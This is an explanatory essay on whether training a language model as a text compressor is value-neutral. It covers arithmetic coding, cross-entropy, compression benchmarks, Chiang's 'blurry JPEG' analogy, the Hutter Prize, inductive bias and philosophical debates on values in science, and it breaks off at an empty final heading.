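# Can compressing human text into a language model be value-neutral?

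## How a language model compresses text

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a stretch of text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. Developers train one by adjusting it until its probabilities closely fit an enormous quantity of human writing. Mathematically, this is the same task as data compression, which means storing a file in fewer bits. Some people conclude that training adds no values, since the program only compresses what humans wrote. Others reply that the model reproduces or exaggerates the values of whoever wrote and selected the text. The dispute depends partly on what "compression" means here, because the word covers two different things.

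Developers train a language model on a corpus, a body of text made up mostly of web pages, along with books and computer code. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model outputs a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and it does this at every position in the corpus. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

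Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the way it began and has no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training, which is later training on instructions, preferences or rewards, turns the base model into an assistant. The link with compression applies to the base model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restricts its main measurements to base models because a post-trained model is fitted to queries and responses, and no longer to the next token of arbitrary text.

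### From probabilities to bits

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to common things and long codes to rare ones. Claude Shannon worked out in 1948 how short the codes can get. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. A token that was certain to come next needs no bits, because the reader of the file could fill it in without a code.

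Summed over a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the cost is

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where each term uses the probability that the model gave to the token, considering everything before it. The average of this sum per token is the code length, also known as the cross-entropy. It is also the training loss, the number that pretraining pushes down. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, point out that the usual software takes natural logarithms instead of base 2, which rescales the number by a constant and changes nothing else.

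A token with probability 0.7 should take 0.515 bits, but a computer can only store whole bits. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by encoding the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1.

Take a corpus that contains "the surgeon said that" 100 times, followed by "he" 70 times and "she" 30 times. A model that matches these proportions gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. Suppose we want to store the pronouns from three such sentences: he, she, he.

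1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and cut it at 0.7. The lower part belongs to "he" and the upper part to "she". The first pronoun is "he", so keep 0 to 0.7.
2. Cut what is left in the same proportions, at 0.49. The second pronoun is "she", so keep the upper part, 0.49 to 0.7.
3. Cut again, at 0.637. The third pronoun is "he", so keep 0.49 to 0.637.
4. Find the shortest string of binary digits that picks out a stretch lying wholly inside the final interval. The digits 100 pick out 0.5 to 0.625, which fits. Store 100.

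The final interval is 0.147 wide, which is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. The ideal code length is −log₂ 0.147, or 2.77 bits, and the actual code used 3. Encoding "he" three times in a row would have taken two bits, and "she" three times in a row six.

To recover the pronouns, the decoder repeats the same cuts and checks which part contains 0.5. The first cut is at 0.7, and 0.5 lies below it, so the first pronoun is "he". The second cut divides 0 to 0.7 at 0.49, and 0.5 lies above it, so the second pronoun is "she". The third cut divides 0.49 to 0.7 at 0.637, and 0.5 lies below it, so the third pronoun is "he". The decoder needs the three digits, the number of pronouns and the same model.

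With a real language model, the interval is cut in different places at each step, because each probability depends on the preceding text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, encode the four letters AIXI as an example. Their example model gives A a probability of 0.45 at the start, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, it gives I a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After the last two letters, the interval is 0.322 to 0.341, and the seven binary digits 0101010 identify a range inside it. A plain text file uses 32 bits for the same letters.

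*Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard bound on the waste from rounding. The expected code length exceeds the cross-entropy by at most two bits for the entire sequence, however long it is. So a model's training loss is, for practical purposes, the size of the file that the model would produce.

Conversely, any compressor implies a set of predictions, since one can try each possible next character and see how much longer the compressed file gets. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate text with gzip, a common compression tool. The output was gibberish, as one would expect from a program that detects little besides repeated strings.

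### Why the loss favours the corpus's own proportions

Write p for the frequencies in the corpus and q for the model's predictions. Then

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The left side, −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x), is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed when the text follows p but the codes are based on q. The first term on the right, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the text is even when its frequencies are known exactly, and no model can have a lower cross-entropy. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the irreducible part of the loss and gives the many ways of phrasing one fact as an example. The last term, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because the codes use the wrong probabilities. It is zero when q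 equals p and positive otherwise.

Training cannot touch H(p), because the corpus is fixed. All it can do is shrink the surcharge. The surgeon corpus shows what that means for models with different leanings:

| Model's prediction (he/she) | Bits for "he" | Bits for "she" | Average bits per pronoun | Surcharge (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 60/40 | 0.737 | 1.322 | 0.912 | 0.031 |
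| 70/30 | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.922 | 0.041 |
| 90/10 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 1.103 | 0.222 |
| 99/1 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 2.003 | 1.122 |

A language model's loss is lowest when its predictions match the frequencies in the corpus. If the corpus uses "he" somewhat more often than "she", a model that predicts 50/50 has a higher loss, and so does a model that exaggerates the skew to 90/10. Extreme exaggeration raises the loss most, and a model that gave "she" a probability of zero would have infinite loss the first time "she" appeared.

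This result has two limits. First, the frequencies p are those of the corpus, where a page that appears twice counts twice. Second, the result describes the minimum of the loss curve, and the curve is rather flat there. A model that is ten points off, at 60/40 or 80/20, uses only 0.03 or 0.04 extra bits per pronoun. If such a pronoun appears once in every thousand bytes of text, the error adds about 0.00004 bits per byte, which is too small to notice on a training chart. A strong 2023 model uses roughly 0.66 bits per byte in total on Wikipedia.

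Researchers also cannot subtract H(p) from the loss to isolate the extra bits caused by the model's mismatch with human text, because they don't know the true distribution of that text. A falling loss shows that the total mismatch is shrinking, but not where the remaining mismatch is. A model with a very low loss could still have a small skew in how it writes about surgeons.

A third limit is that q is a set of probabilities, and a decoding rule has to pick tokens from it to produce text. If the rule always picked the most likely token, a model that had learned a 70/30 split perfectly would write "he" every time.

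### What happened when researchers built the compressors

Delétang and colleagues applied the theory in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. They connected each model to an arithmetic coder and compressed enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006. Because the models could handle only short contexts, the researchers fed them the file in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. The largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

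| Compressor | Compressed size (% of original) | The same, with the model's parameters counted |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla shrank the file to about a quarter of what gzip managed. It even beat specialist formats on material quite unlike its mostly textual corpus. Patches of photographs came down to 48.0 per cent of their size, against 58.5 for PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent, against 30.3 for FLAC. (These are the figures in the paper's results table; its abstract gives better ones for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4.)

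As the last column shows, Chinchilla is impractical for storing one gigabyte of Wikipedia, because its parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind saves more space than it takes up only when it compresses terabytes of data.

The researchers trained the small transformer only on Wikipedia text. It compressed other Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the photographs. No lossless compressor can shorten every possible file, and one that shortens some kinds of input must lengthen others. A model's code length for a text therefore depends on both the text and how closely it resembles the model's training corpus.

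Later work has reduced the size of model needed. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to compress enwik9 to 8.10 per cent of its original size, with the same chunk size and again without counting the parameters. This is slightly better than Chinchilla, which has about nine times as many parameters. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, reports 11.74 per cent on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file, using a model with only 135 million parameters and some additional statistical methods. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the model, at 500 megabytes, is still five times the size of the text it compresses.

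*Diffuse to Compress* (Nardone and Ferragina, 2026) reports that general-purpose compressors still run up to a million times faster than language-model compressors, and describes existing neural compressors as not yet practical.

Developers minimise code length because models that compress well turn out to be capable, not to save disk space. Huang and colleagues tested how well 31 public models compressed text collected after most of them were trained. They found that models needing fewer bits per character scored higher on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, with a correlation between bits per character and score of about −0.95 in each area. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gives an intuitive reason in a 2023 essay. The best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums is to write a calculator program, because the rules of arithmetic take less room than the sums.

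### The model with and without its corrections

All of these measurements concern lossless compression, which recovers the original exactly. The compressed object consists of the model and the stream of bits from the arithmetic coder. The stream works as a list of corrections, with more bits where the model predicted worse. Pan and colleagues describe training as building a two-part code, in which regularities go into the model and everything else goes into the stream.

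The decoder needs both parts, and its copy of the model has to give probabilities identical to those of the encoder's copy. A small numerical difference can move a cut point, and then every later token may come out wrong. Tacconelli therefore runs the model at full 32-bit precision and warns that exact reproduction needs the same hardware and software at both ends.

One can describe pretraining itself as lossless compression of the corpus, using a scheme called prequential coding. The sender encodes each piece of data with the current model, then trains the model on that piece. The receiver decodes the piece and repeats the same training step, so the sender needs to transmit only the training script and the encoded data, not the parameters. Delétang and colleagues mention the scheme but set it aside because the receiver would have to redo the training, which would take too much compute for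 their models.

In ordinary pretraining, nobody writes out the compressed stream. The loss measures how long it would have been, and the developer keeps only the model. This is compression in the second sense, and it is lossy. Without the stream to correct its predictions, the model can reproduce its corpus only approximately, and the original text generally can't be recovered from it.

Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla a passage from a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, cut off mid-sentence as it discusses a hereditary peer who also holds a life peerage. The article goes on to explain that such a peer stays in the House without needing an election. Chinchilla's continuations were fluent and on topic, but they discussed which of the two titles the peer may use instead. With the correction stream, the same model would have reproduced the article exactly.

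Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that losing information is essential to training. They followed a 7-billion-parameter open model, OLMo2, through pretraining and estimated how much information its internal representations carried about the input text and about the text to come. Both quantities rose at first, but later the model discarded information about the input that did not help with prediction. They measured loss in how the model represents a passage, which is not quite the same as loss of the corpus from its parameters, but the same pressure to discard what doesn't help prediction applies to both. They conclude that "compression is inherently opinionated" because some information must be discarded, though which information is lost and whose text it came from are separate questions.

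*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) is the best-known statement of the lossy view. It begins with a German construction company whose staff noticed in 2013 that their Xerox photocopier was changing floor plans. Three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres were all labelled 14.13 in the copy. To save space, the photocopier stored only one copy of patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike, so two rooms had labels that were perfectly sharp but wrong. Chiang argues that ChatGPT keeps the gist of the web in the way a JPEG keeps the gist of a photograph, and that its fabrications are compression artefacts that a reader can detect only by checking the originals.

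Chiang's account of what a model keeps holds up well, since the parameters are not an archive and an error in the output looks no different from a fact. But he likens the model to an image program that fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, and this misdescribes the error. If a corpus has seventy "he"s for every thirty "she"s, a language model writes one pronoun or the other each time, rather than a blend of the two, and how often it writes each reflects the corpus. If the model distorts 70/30 into 90/10, a reader can detect this only by counting pronouns over many outputs, not by checking any single sentence against a source.

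JPEG's designers decided what was safe to lose. The format drops colour variations that the human eye hardly registers, as Conklin and colleagues note. Pretraining has no preset list of what to drop, and keeps whatever shortens the code for its corpus. The loss is also harder to measure. A photograph provides a fixed original for comparison, but Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that text usually does not. The same content can be worded in many ways, so one has to decide what ought to survive before measuring how much has been lost.

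A language model probably stores some passages more or less whole, so Chiang goes too far in claiming that a search for an exact quotation would never succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that moving from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one cut the Wikipedia file only from 8.93 to 8.10 per cent of its original size, but cut the complete works of Shakespeare from 13.97 to 4.74 per cent. Better general prediction could hardly explain such a large drop in one text, whereas near-verbatim storage of a much-copied author would. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, not a finding the researchers report.

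He also says his analogy would no longer hold if models produced text good enough to train new models on. That condition tests the quality of a model's text, not whether the corpus can be recovered from the model. A model could write better prose than its corpus contains and still be unable to reproduce the corpus.

The most important mismatch is that the title refers to ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant whose answers also reflect a second round of training that did not aim to reproduce the web. If ChatGPT leans one way on a contested question, the lean may come from the corpus, from compression during pretraining, or from what its developers did afterwards, and the blurry JPEG analogy covers only the first two.

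## What "value-neutral" could mean, and the case for neutrality

Someone who calls a language model value-neutral could mean any of four things:

- The model has a neutral objective: the quantity that training minimises contains no reference to values.
- It is a faithful model, one that reproduces attitudes in the same proportions as its corpus.
- It has a representative corpus, which holds views and ways of speaking in the same proportions as some stated population, such as the adults of one country.
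- It gives even-handed output, so that its answers favour no side of a contested question.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Three imaginary corpora show how.

Suppose a developer trains a model on fifty years of a political party's newspaper. The objective is neutral in the sense that the loss formula is the same as for any other text. If training goes well, the model is also faithful to the corpus, praising the party's leaders about as often as the paper did. But the corpus does not represent the country's voters, and the model's answers would not be even-handed.

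Suppose 80 per cent of a population is prejudiced against some minority, and the developer collects a perfectly representative sample of what everyone writes about that minority. A faithful model will express the prejudice about 80 per cent of the time when it writes about the minority, so its output will still be lopsided.

For the last corpus, an editor cuts and adds text until both sides of every dispute get equal space. A model that faithfully reproduces this corpus takes each side half the time. Its answers are even-handed overall, unless the decoding rule always picks the likelier side, but any single answer may be one-sided. The corpus is also unrepresentative of public opinion, unless the public is evenly split on every dispute.

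| Corpus | Neutral objective | Faithful model | Representative corpus | Even-handed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party's newspaper | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perfect sample, 80% prejudiced | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edited to 50/50 | Yes | Yes | Only if the public is evenly split | Roughly, over many answers |

The "faithful" column assumes that training goes well. A model that turned a 70/30 split into 90/10 would be unfaithful, though its objective would be just as neutral. The objective is neutral in every row, so no one can use its neutrality to work out which of these models they have.

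The editor of the 50/50 corpus also has to decide which questions count as disputes. The age of the Earth is a dispute to some people and not to others, and many real disputes have more than two sides. Even-handedness therefore always depends on someone's list of questions and sides. Poibeau (2024), in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, argues that bias means deviation from a norm and that no universal norm exists here, so removing bias itself expresses a point of view. His example is associations between gender and profession, which some people see as an obvious bias to remove but people in other countries and political camps experience differently. The paper is a position paper with no experiments, but its argument is about definitions and doesn't need any.

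### The argument for neutrality

The usual argument starts from the objective and tries to reach a conclusion about the model:

1. Pretraining minimises code length.
2. Code length contains no reference to values.
3. So pretraining adds no values of its own.
4. So any slant in the model belongs to the people who wrote the text.

There are good reasons to call pretraining value-neutral. It applies the same loss formula to a sermon and a recipe, and no one at the developer marks opinions as right or wrong. Exaggeration also raises the loss, as the surgeon corpus showed.

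Advocates of compression as an objective test have a more ambitious version. In *The C-Prize*, James Bowery (2005) proposed a cash prize for the smallest program that prints a large body of human writing exactly. He based the idea on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it.

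Bowery first wanted the corpus to be a terabyte of web text. Matt Mahoney, a compression researcher, replied that few people had the computing power for that, and Bowery suggested Wikipedia instead. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter put up 50,000 euros, and the contest opened in August 2006 as the Hutter Prize, with 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to compress. Its web page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, now lists enwik9 as the file to compress. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla on the same file. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed it to 110.8 million bytes, or 11.1 per cent of its size. Unlike Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent, that figure includes the decompressor.

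In *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, Bowery (2006) called the prize an "objective" measure of machine intelligence. He also expected it to work as an "epistemological tournament" between bodies of human knowledge, from political science to physics. The theories that shortened the file most would win, regardless of who believed them.

Minimizing file size could lead a compressor to separate fact from opinion. Suppose two editors each write half of an encyclopedia's articles on a civil war. One calls the rebels "insurgents" 95 per cent of the time and "freedom fighters" otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The terms are split 50/50 overall, so a compressor that ignores authorship needs one bit per mention, or ten bits for an article with ten mentions. A compressor that distinguishes the editors uses one bit to record who wrote the article and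 about 0.29 bits per mention, or about 3.9 bits for the same article. It compresses better because it represents each slant as belonging to a particular editor.

Bowery had something like this in mind when he said that Wikipedia's full edit history, about ten times the size of the current text, would make a better corpus. He thought it would help in "ferreting out how various points of view bias content" and lead to an AI that could consider the source of an assertion. On this view, a slant is one more regularity in the data, and whatever stays the same whoever is writing is the best candidate for a fact. Mahoney doubted that the edits would add much, because they consist largely of near-identical texts that are easy to compress.

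Repeating a falsehood should not give it much advantage either. A program can record that a sentence occurs a billion times by storing the sentence once with a 30-bit counter. A true claim may need no bits if it follows from other things in the file.

This version is better than the four-line argument because it does not assume that the sources are fair. Bowery himself named "systemic bias" as the first drawback of using Wikipedia, because its procedures favour people who are able and willing to contribute under them. He added that it was unclear how to identify that bias, let alone measure its effect.

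### Knowing who says what does not choose a voice

The arithmetic about the two editors is correct, and a model trained to minimise code length does gain by inferring who is writing. But this method detects only slants that differ between sources. If both editors write "insurgents", knowing which one is writing doesn't help predict the word, and the compressor gains nothing by modelling it as a viewpoint. A model trained on the party newspaper has almost nothing to compare the party line with. In the prejudiced population, the dissenting 20 per cent would at least show that the prejudice was one of two views, but anything that everybody took for granted would look like a fact.

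The point about repetition is also weaker than it seems. A repeated sentence takes few bits to store because the compressor has learned to assign it a high probability. If a compressor can store the billionth copy of a false sentence in almost no bits, it would also be very likely to complete that sentence when given the opening words.

Then there is the question of what the model writes when somebody asks it something. Mahoney gave the relevant formula in the 2005 discussion. A program that has the right probabilities for conversations can answer a question q by drawing a response r with probability P(r | q) = P(qr) / P(q). If the corpus has several sources, that probability is a weighted average over them:

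P(r | q) = Σ P(s | q) × P(r | s, q),

where s runs over the sources. Knowing who says what gives the last factor, the probability that a particular source would give that response. The other factor, P(s | q), is the probability that this source is the one writing, given how the question reads.

Suppose a government gazette supplies 80 per cent of the text about a strike and a union paper supplies 20 per cent. The gazette calls the strike unlawful 95 per cent of the time, and the union paper 10 per cent. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will call the strike unlawful with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78 if the question uses wording that is equally common in both papers. If the question contains a phrase that is nine times as common in the union paper, the gazette's weight falls to about 31 per cent, the union paper's rises to about 69 per cent, and the probability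 drops to 0.36.

The first number depends on how much each side published, and the second also depends on how the user words the question, so neither is a judgement about the strike. A real benefit of modelling sources separately is that the model could answer "What did the union paper say?" very well. But when the question names no source, the answer depends on the weight given to each one. In a base model, the corpus and the prompt determine those weights, while in an assistant the developer can set them in post-training.

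The prize and pretraining also measure different things. The prize counts the size of the decompressor, so hard-coding a fact or a falsehood adds to a contestant's total. The pretraining loss doesn't count the size of the parameters, so the argument that unsupported claims increase the total size applies to a large language model only indirectly. David Kinny objected to the contest itself in the discussion under Bowery's announcement, saying that a program tuned to the statistics of one file would beat a more general and more intelligent one. Mahoney accepted that the winner would probably be tuned to the file, and said that this was why the size of the decompressor counted. The tournament between bodies of knowledge is therefore a contest to fit one sample of the English Wikipedia from 2006. The prize's page calls this sample "hopefully representative", but doesn't say what population it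 should represent.

### What a learner has to add

The training objective and the corpus together don't determine what the model will do on text unlike anything in the corpus. So even if code length contains no reference to values, it doesn't follow that pretraining adds none.

The corpus in which surgeons are "he" 70 per cent of the time might also include nurses, who are "he" 10 per cent of the time, but no pronoun for a perfusionist, the person who runs the heart-lung machine during surgery. A model must still give "he" some probability after "the perfusionist said that". One model might give it 0.7, as for surgeons, and another 0.1, as for nurses. Both can have exactly the same code length on the corpus, because the case never comes up there. The difference must come from something other than the corpus, such as the design of the network, its random starting values or the way the training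 software adjusts it.

Machine learning researchers call this extra ingredient inductive bias. The term comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In a 1980 passage that Gordon and desJardins quote, he defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here. A learner without any could memorise its examples but would have no grounds for predicting anything about a new one.

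No inductive bias suits every situation. In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2025) explains the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learning method does badly in some possible worlds. He also notes that a method with a fully neutral starting point could perhaps claim to extract only what the data contain, but that philosophers generally accept that no such starting point exists.

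The classic no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible datasets, nearly all of which are close to random noise. Real data are much more regular, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that neural networks share this tilt towards simplicity. The researchers found that networks designed for one kind of data, such as images, could compress data from unrelated fields. So one broad preference may suit many subjects, and the choice of inductive bias is less arbitrary than the theorems suggest. The researchers also found that language models with random parameters favour simple sequences before any training, so that preference does not come from the corpus.

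### Simple in which language?

An advocate of compression can reply that simplicity is the only neutral preference, so the learner should favour whatever has the shortest description. Solomonoff prediction is the purest form of this idea. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, however. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) takes LISP and Python as its example. Write C(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. Then there is a constant b such that, for every x,

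|C_LISP(x) − C_Python(x)| ≤ b.

The reason is that attaching a LISP interpreter written in Python turns any LISP program into a Python program. The interpreter adds the same number of bits every time, and the same method works in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem. The lecture notes comment that this constant added length may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same defence and proposes putting existing knowledge in front of the data as a practical remedy. In the extreme case, this knowledge would be all of science, so the string would always be long.

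Critics reply that one can rig a language to make a chosen output count as simple. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to change an ordinary language so that one very short program triggers a long program of your choice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies this to prediction. In a "natural" language, a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros that later switches to ones, while in a "gruesome" language the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, a predictor using the natural language favours another zero, and one using the gruesome language favours a one. With more data, their predictions would eventually agree, but the invariance theorem, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out, gives no information about how soon, and its constant can be arbitrarily large.

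As a rough example of a social skew, suppose one reference language needs a million more bits than another, the length of a 125-kilobyte interpreter, to state the hypothesis that surgeons are "he" 70 per cent of the time instead of 60. If the true split is 70/30, predicting 60/40 uses 0.031 extra bits per pronoun, so it would take about 32 million pronouns to offset the million bits. A corpus of trillions of tokens might contain that many for common words, but not for rare ones such as "perfusionist". The theorem limits the difference over a whole file, but that difference could still fall on one topic that the file barely covers.

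This is a worst case, and no one has shown that ordinary languages differ in such a targeted way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also reports that when the task is to predict a computable sequence, changing the reference language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. There is no such guarantee for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that also chooses actions, and a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences for it. Pretraining is a prediction task, so the result about prediction is the relevant one, and it offers some reassurance to defenders of neutrality.

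Real networks do not search through programs. Sterkenburg suggests that in modern deep learning, the inductive bias comes from the network's architecture and the rule that adjusts its weights. Engineers choose both mostly because they work.

### Are such preferences values?

So training adds something not in the corpus. Whether it adds values depends on whether a preference for one generalisation over another can be a value. Philosophers of science have argued over a very similar question for decades.

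The traditional position is the value-free ideal. Its defenders accept that values influence which subjects scientists study, and that evidence alone never singles out one theory, so scientists need further standards. Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of these standards is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. According to the ideal, scientists deciding whether to accept a conclusion may rely only on such epistemic values, which supposedly help them find the truth, and not on moral or political values.

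The philosopher Richard Rudner argued against the ideal in 1953, using what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want more certainty about the buckles on seat belts than about those on trouser belts. Heather Douglas later added that other people act on what scientists say, so scientists have a duty to consider what happens if they are wrong.

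A well-known reply, usually credited to Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A base model fits this description unusually well, since it produces only probabilities. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that 0.7 is the right number, which may also be wrong. Defenders answer that having a degree of confidence doesn't involve accepting anything.

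Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) extends the dispute to machine learning. She sets aside the social patterns in data and the commercial pressures on engineers, and argues that even a superhuman engineer could not build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world. She allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to merely assigning probabilities. But most machine-learning programs also classify people or make decisions, so a defence of neutrality that covers only probabilities would leave out nearly all of them. A language model goes beyond assigning probabilities when a decoding rule takes a 0.7 probability for "he" and outputs the word. A developer who picks a rule that writes "he" every time has decided that the error in the other 30 per cent of cases is tolerable.

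Johnson also argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that no one can cleanly separate epistemic values, such as simplicity, from social ones. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. The trials had relied on the simpler assumption that there is one kind of patient, and in a society that treats men as the standard case, that patient was male. So, Johnson argues, a preference for simplicity brought a social hierarchy into the result without anyone intending it.

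The example supports a weaker conclusion than hers. The trials' error was a factual one about metabolism, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to test women separately. But the example does show that a preference with a purely epistemic motive can still harm one group in particular. Nobody can check for every error, and it is also hard to choose which to look for without some idea of which ones matter.

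In his reply to Johnson, Sterkenburg distinguishes between kinds of reasons for a design. His main example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. They based its design on the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts too. That is a belief about images, and it is difficult to find a moral or political view in it. Sterkenburg also questions the logic of using values to justify assumptions about unseen cases. If no such assumption has an ultimate justification, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, then moral values can't provide one either.

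Sterkenburg still thinks that practical choices are unavoidable in designing learning algorithms. LeCun's group, for example, could not train directly on the number of misread digits because their method needed a smooth function, so they used squared error, which was convenient but not clearly the best choice. Sterkenburg also doubts that an algorithm's design can be fully separated from its social purpose. He and Johnson therefore agree that no real system is free of non-epistemic choices. They disagree about whether epistemic reasons are anything more than values in disguise, and Sterkenburg has the better case on that point.

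Code length has a strong epistemic justification, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. Squared error on the probabilities is also lowest there, but the two measures penalise misses differently. Code length penalises a model much more for giving almost no probability to something that then occurs. It also counts all bits alike, so a misjudged slur and a misjudged comma add the same penalty if the model gave them the same probability. A developer can have good reasons for weighting errors this way, but those reasons are not part of the formula.

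If Sterkenburg is right, pretraining's built-in preferences need not express any moral view, so the claim that pretraining adds no values holds in a limited sense. But it still doesn't follow that any slant belongs to the writers. Suppose the model calls perfusionists "he" because a simple rule, that people who work in operating theatres are men, fit the text about surgeons well enough. The writers described the surgeons, but none of them wrote anything about the sex of perfusionists. The learning algorithm extended the rule to that job. The writers didn't choose the corpus either. A model trained on a party's newspaper has the party's slant because a developer decided to train it on that newspaper.

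## Whether the model keeps the values of its sources

A model should pick up the attitudes in its corpus, because attitudes help to predict text. If nine out of ten posts about a minority on a forum end in an insult, pretraining pushes the model towards predicting insults, just as the surgeon corpus pushed it towards "he". Pretraining would also push it towards predicting thanks if nine out of ten posts on a forum ended in thanks.

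### Resnik's nurses

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues from this that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. It is a position paper with no experiments. Its main example is three statements about nurses that are statistically true in America today: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

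The first statement is part of what "nurse" means. The second could have been false, but nobody minds if a visitor uses it to find a nurse in a hospital corridor. The third could also have been false, and using it is often wrong. Most people would think a party guest rude for assuming that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even though he may be statistically right.

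In a corpus, definitions, acceptable generalisations and unacceptable ones all appear only as patterns in which words occur together. "Nurse" appears far more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means. It appears far more often with "she" than with "he" because most nurses are currently women and because of what people expect of women. Resnik claims that a learner that has only these frequencies cannot tell the three kinds of pattern apart.

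He also points out that models learn indirect associations. "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely occur in the same text, but both often occur near "outnumbered", and a model can connect them through that word. Much longer chains are possible. In the same way, a model could come to associate a group with a trait even if no one in the corpus stated the connection.

The argument's weak point is that a corpus also contains a lot of writing about prejudice. People write articles about why you shouldn't assume that a nurse is a woman, but hardly anyone writes one about why you shouldn't assume that a nurse wears blue. So the text contains evidence of which generalisations are acceptable and which aren't, and a model that predicts text well should pick up at least some of it.

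Resnik considers a version of this objection. He concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinction, but thinks that anyone who disagrees should offer a counter-argument or evidence. He doesn't consider a model's own answers sufficient evidence, because models can give unprejudiced answers to direct questions and still produce prejudiced judgments about people based on their dialect.

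The objection defeats the claim that a model has no basis for telling the cases apart, but it does less to answer the worry behind that claim. The model with the lowest loss would condemn the stereotype when continuing an article about sexism and refer to a nurse as "she" when continuing a hospital story, because writers of such texts mostly do the same. Pretraining rewards a model for learning the distinction where it helps predict the next word, which it usually doesn't in a hospital story. Articles against the stereotype also have to describe it, which adds a few more examples of "nurse" appearing with "she".

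Resnik limits his conclusion to models trained on a huge and mostly unselected sample of human text. He accepts that a carefully selected corpus might lead to less bias.

### Moral distinctions inside base models

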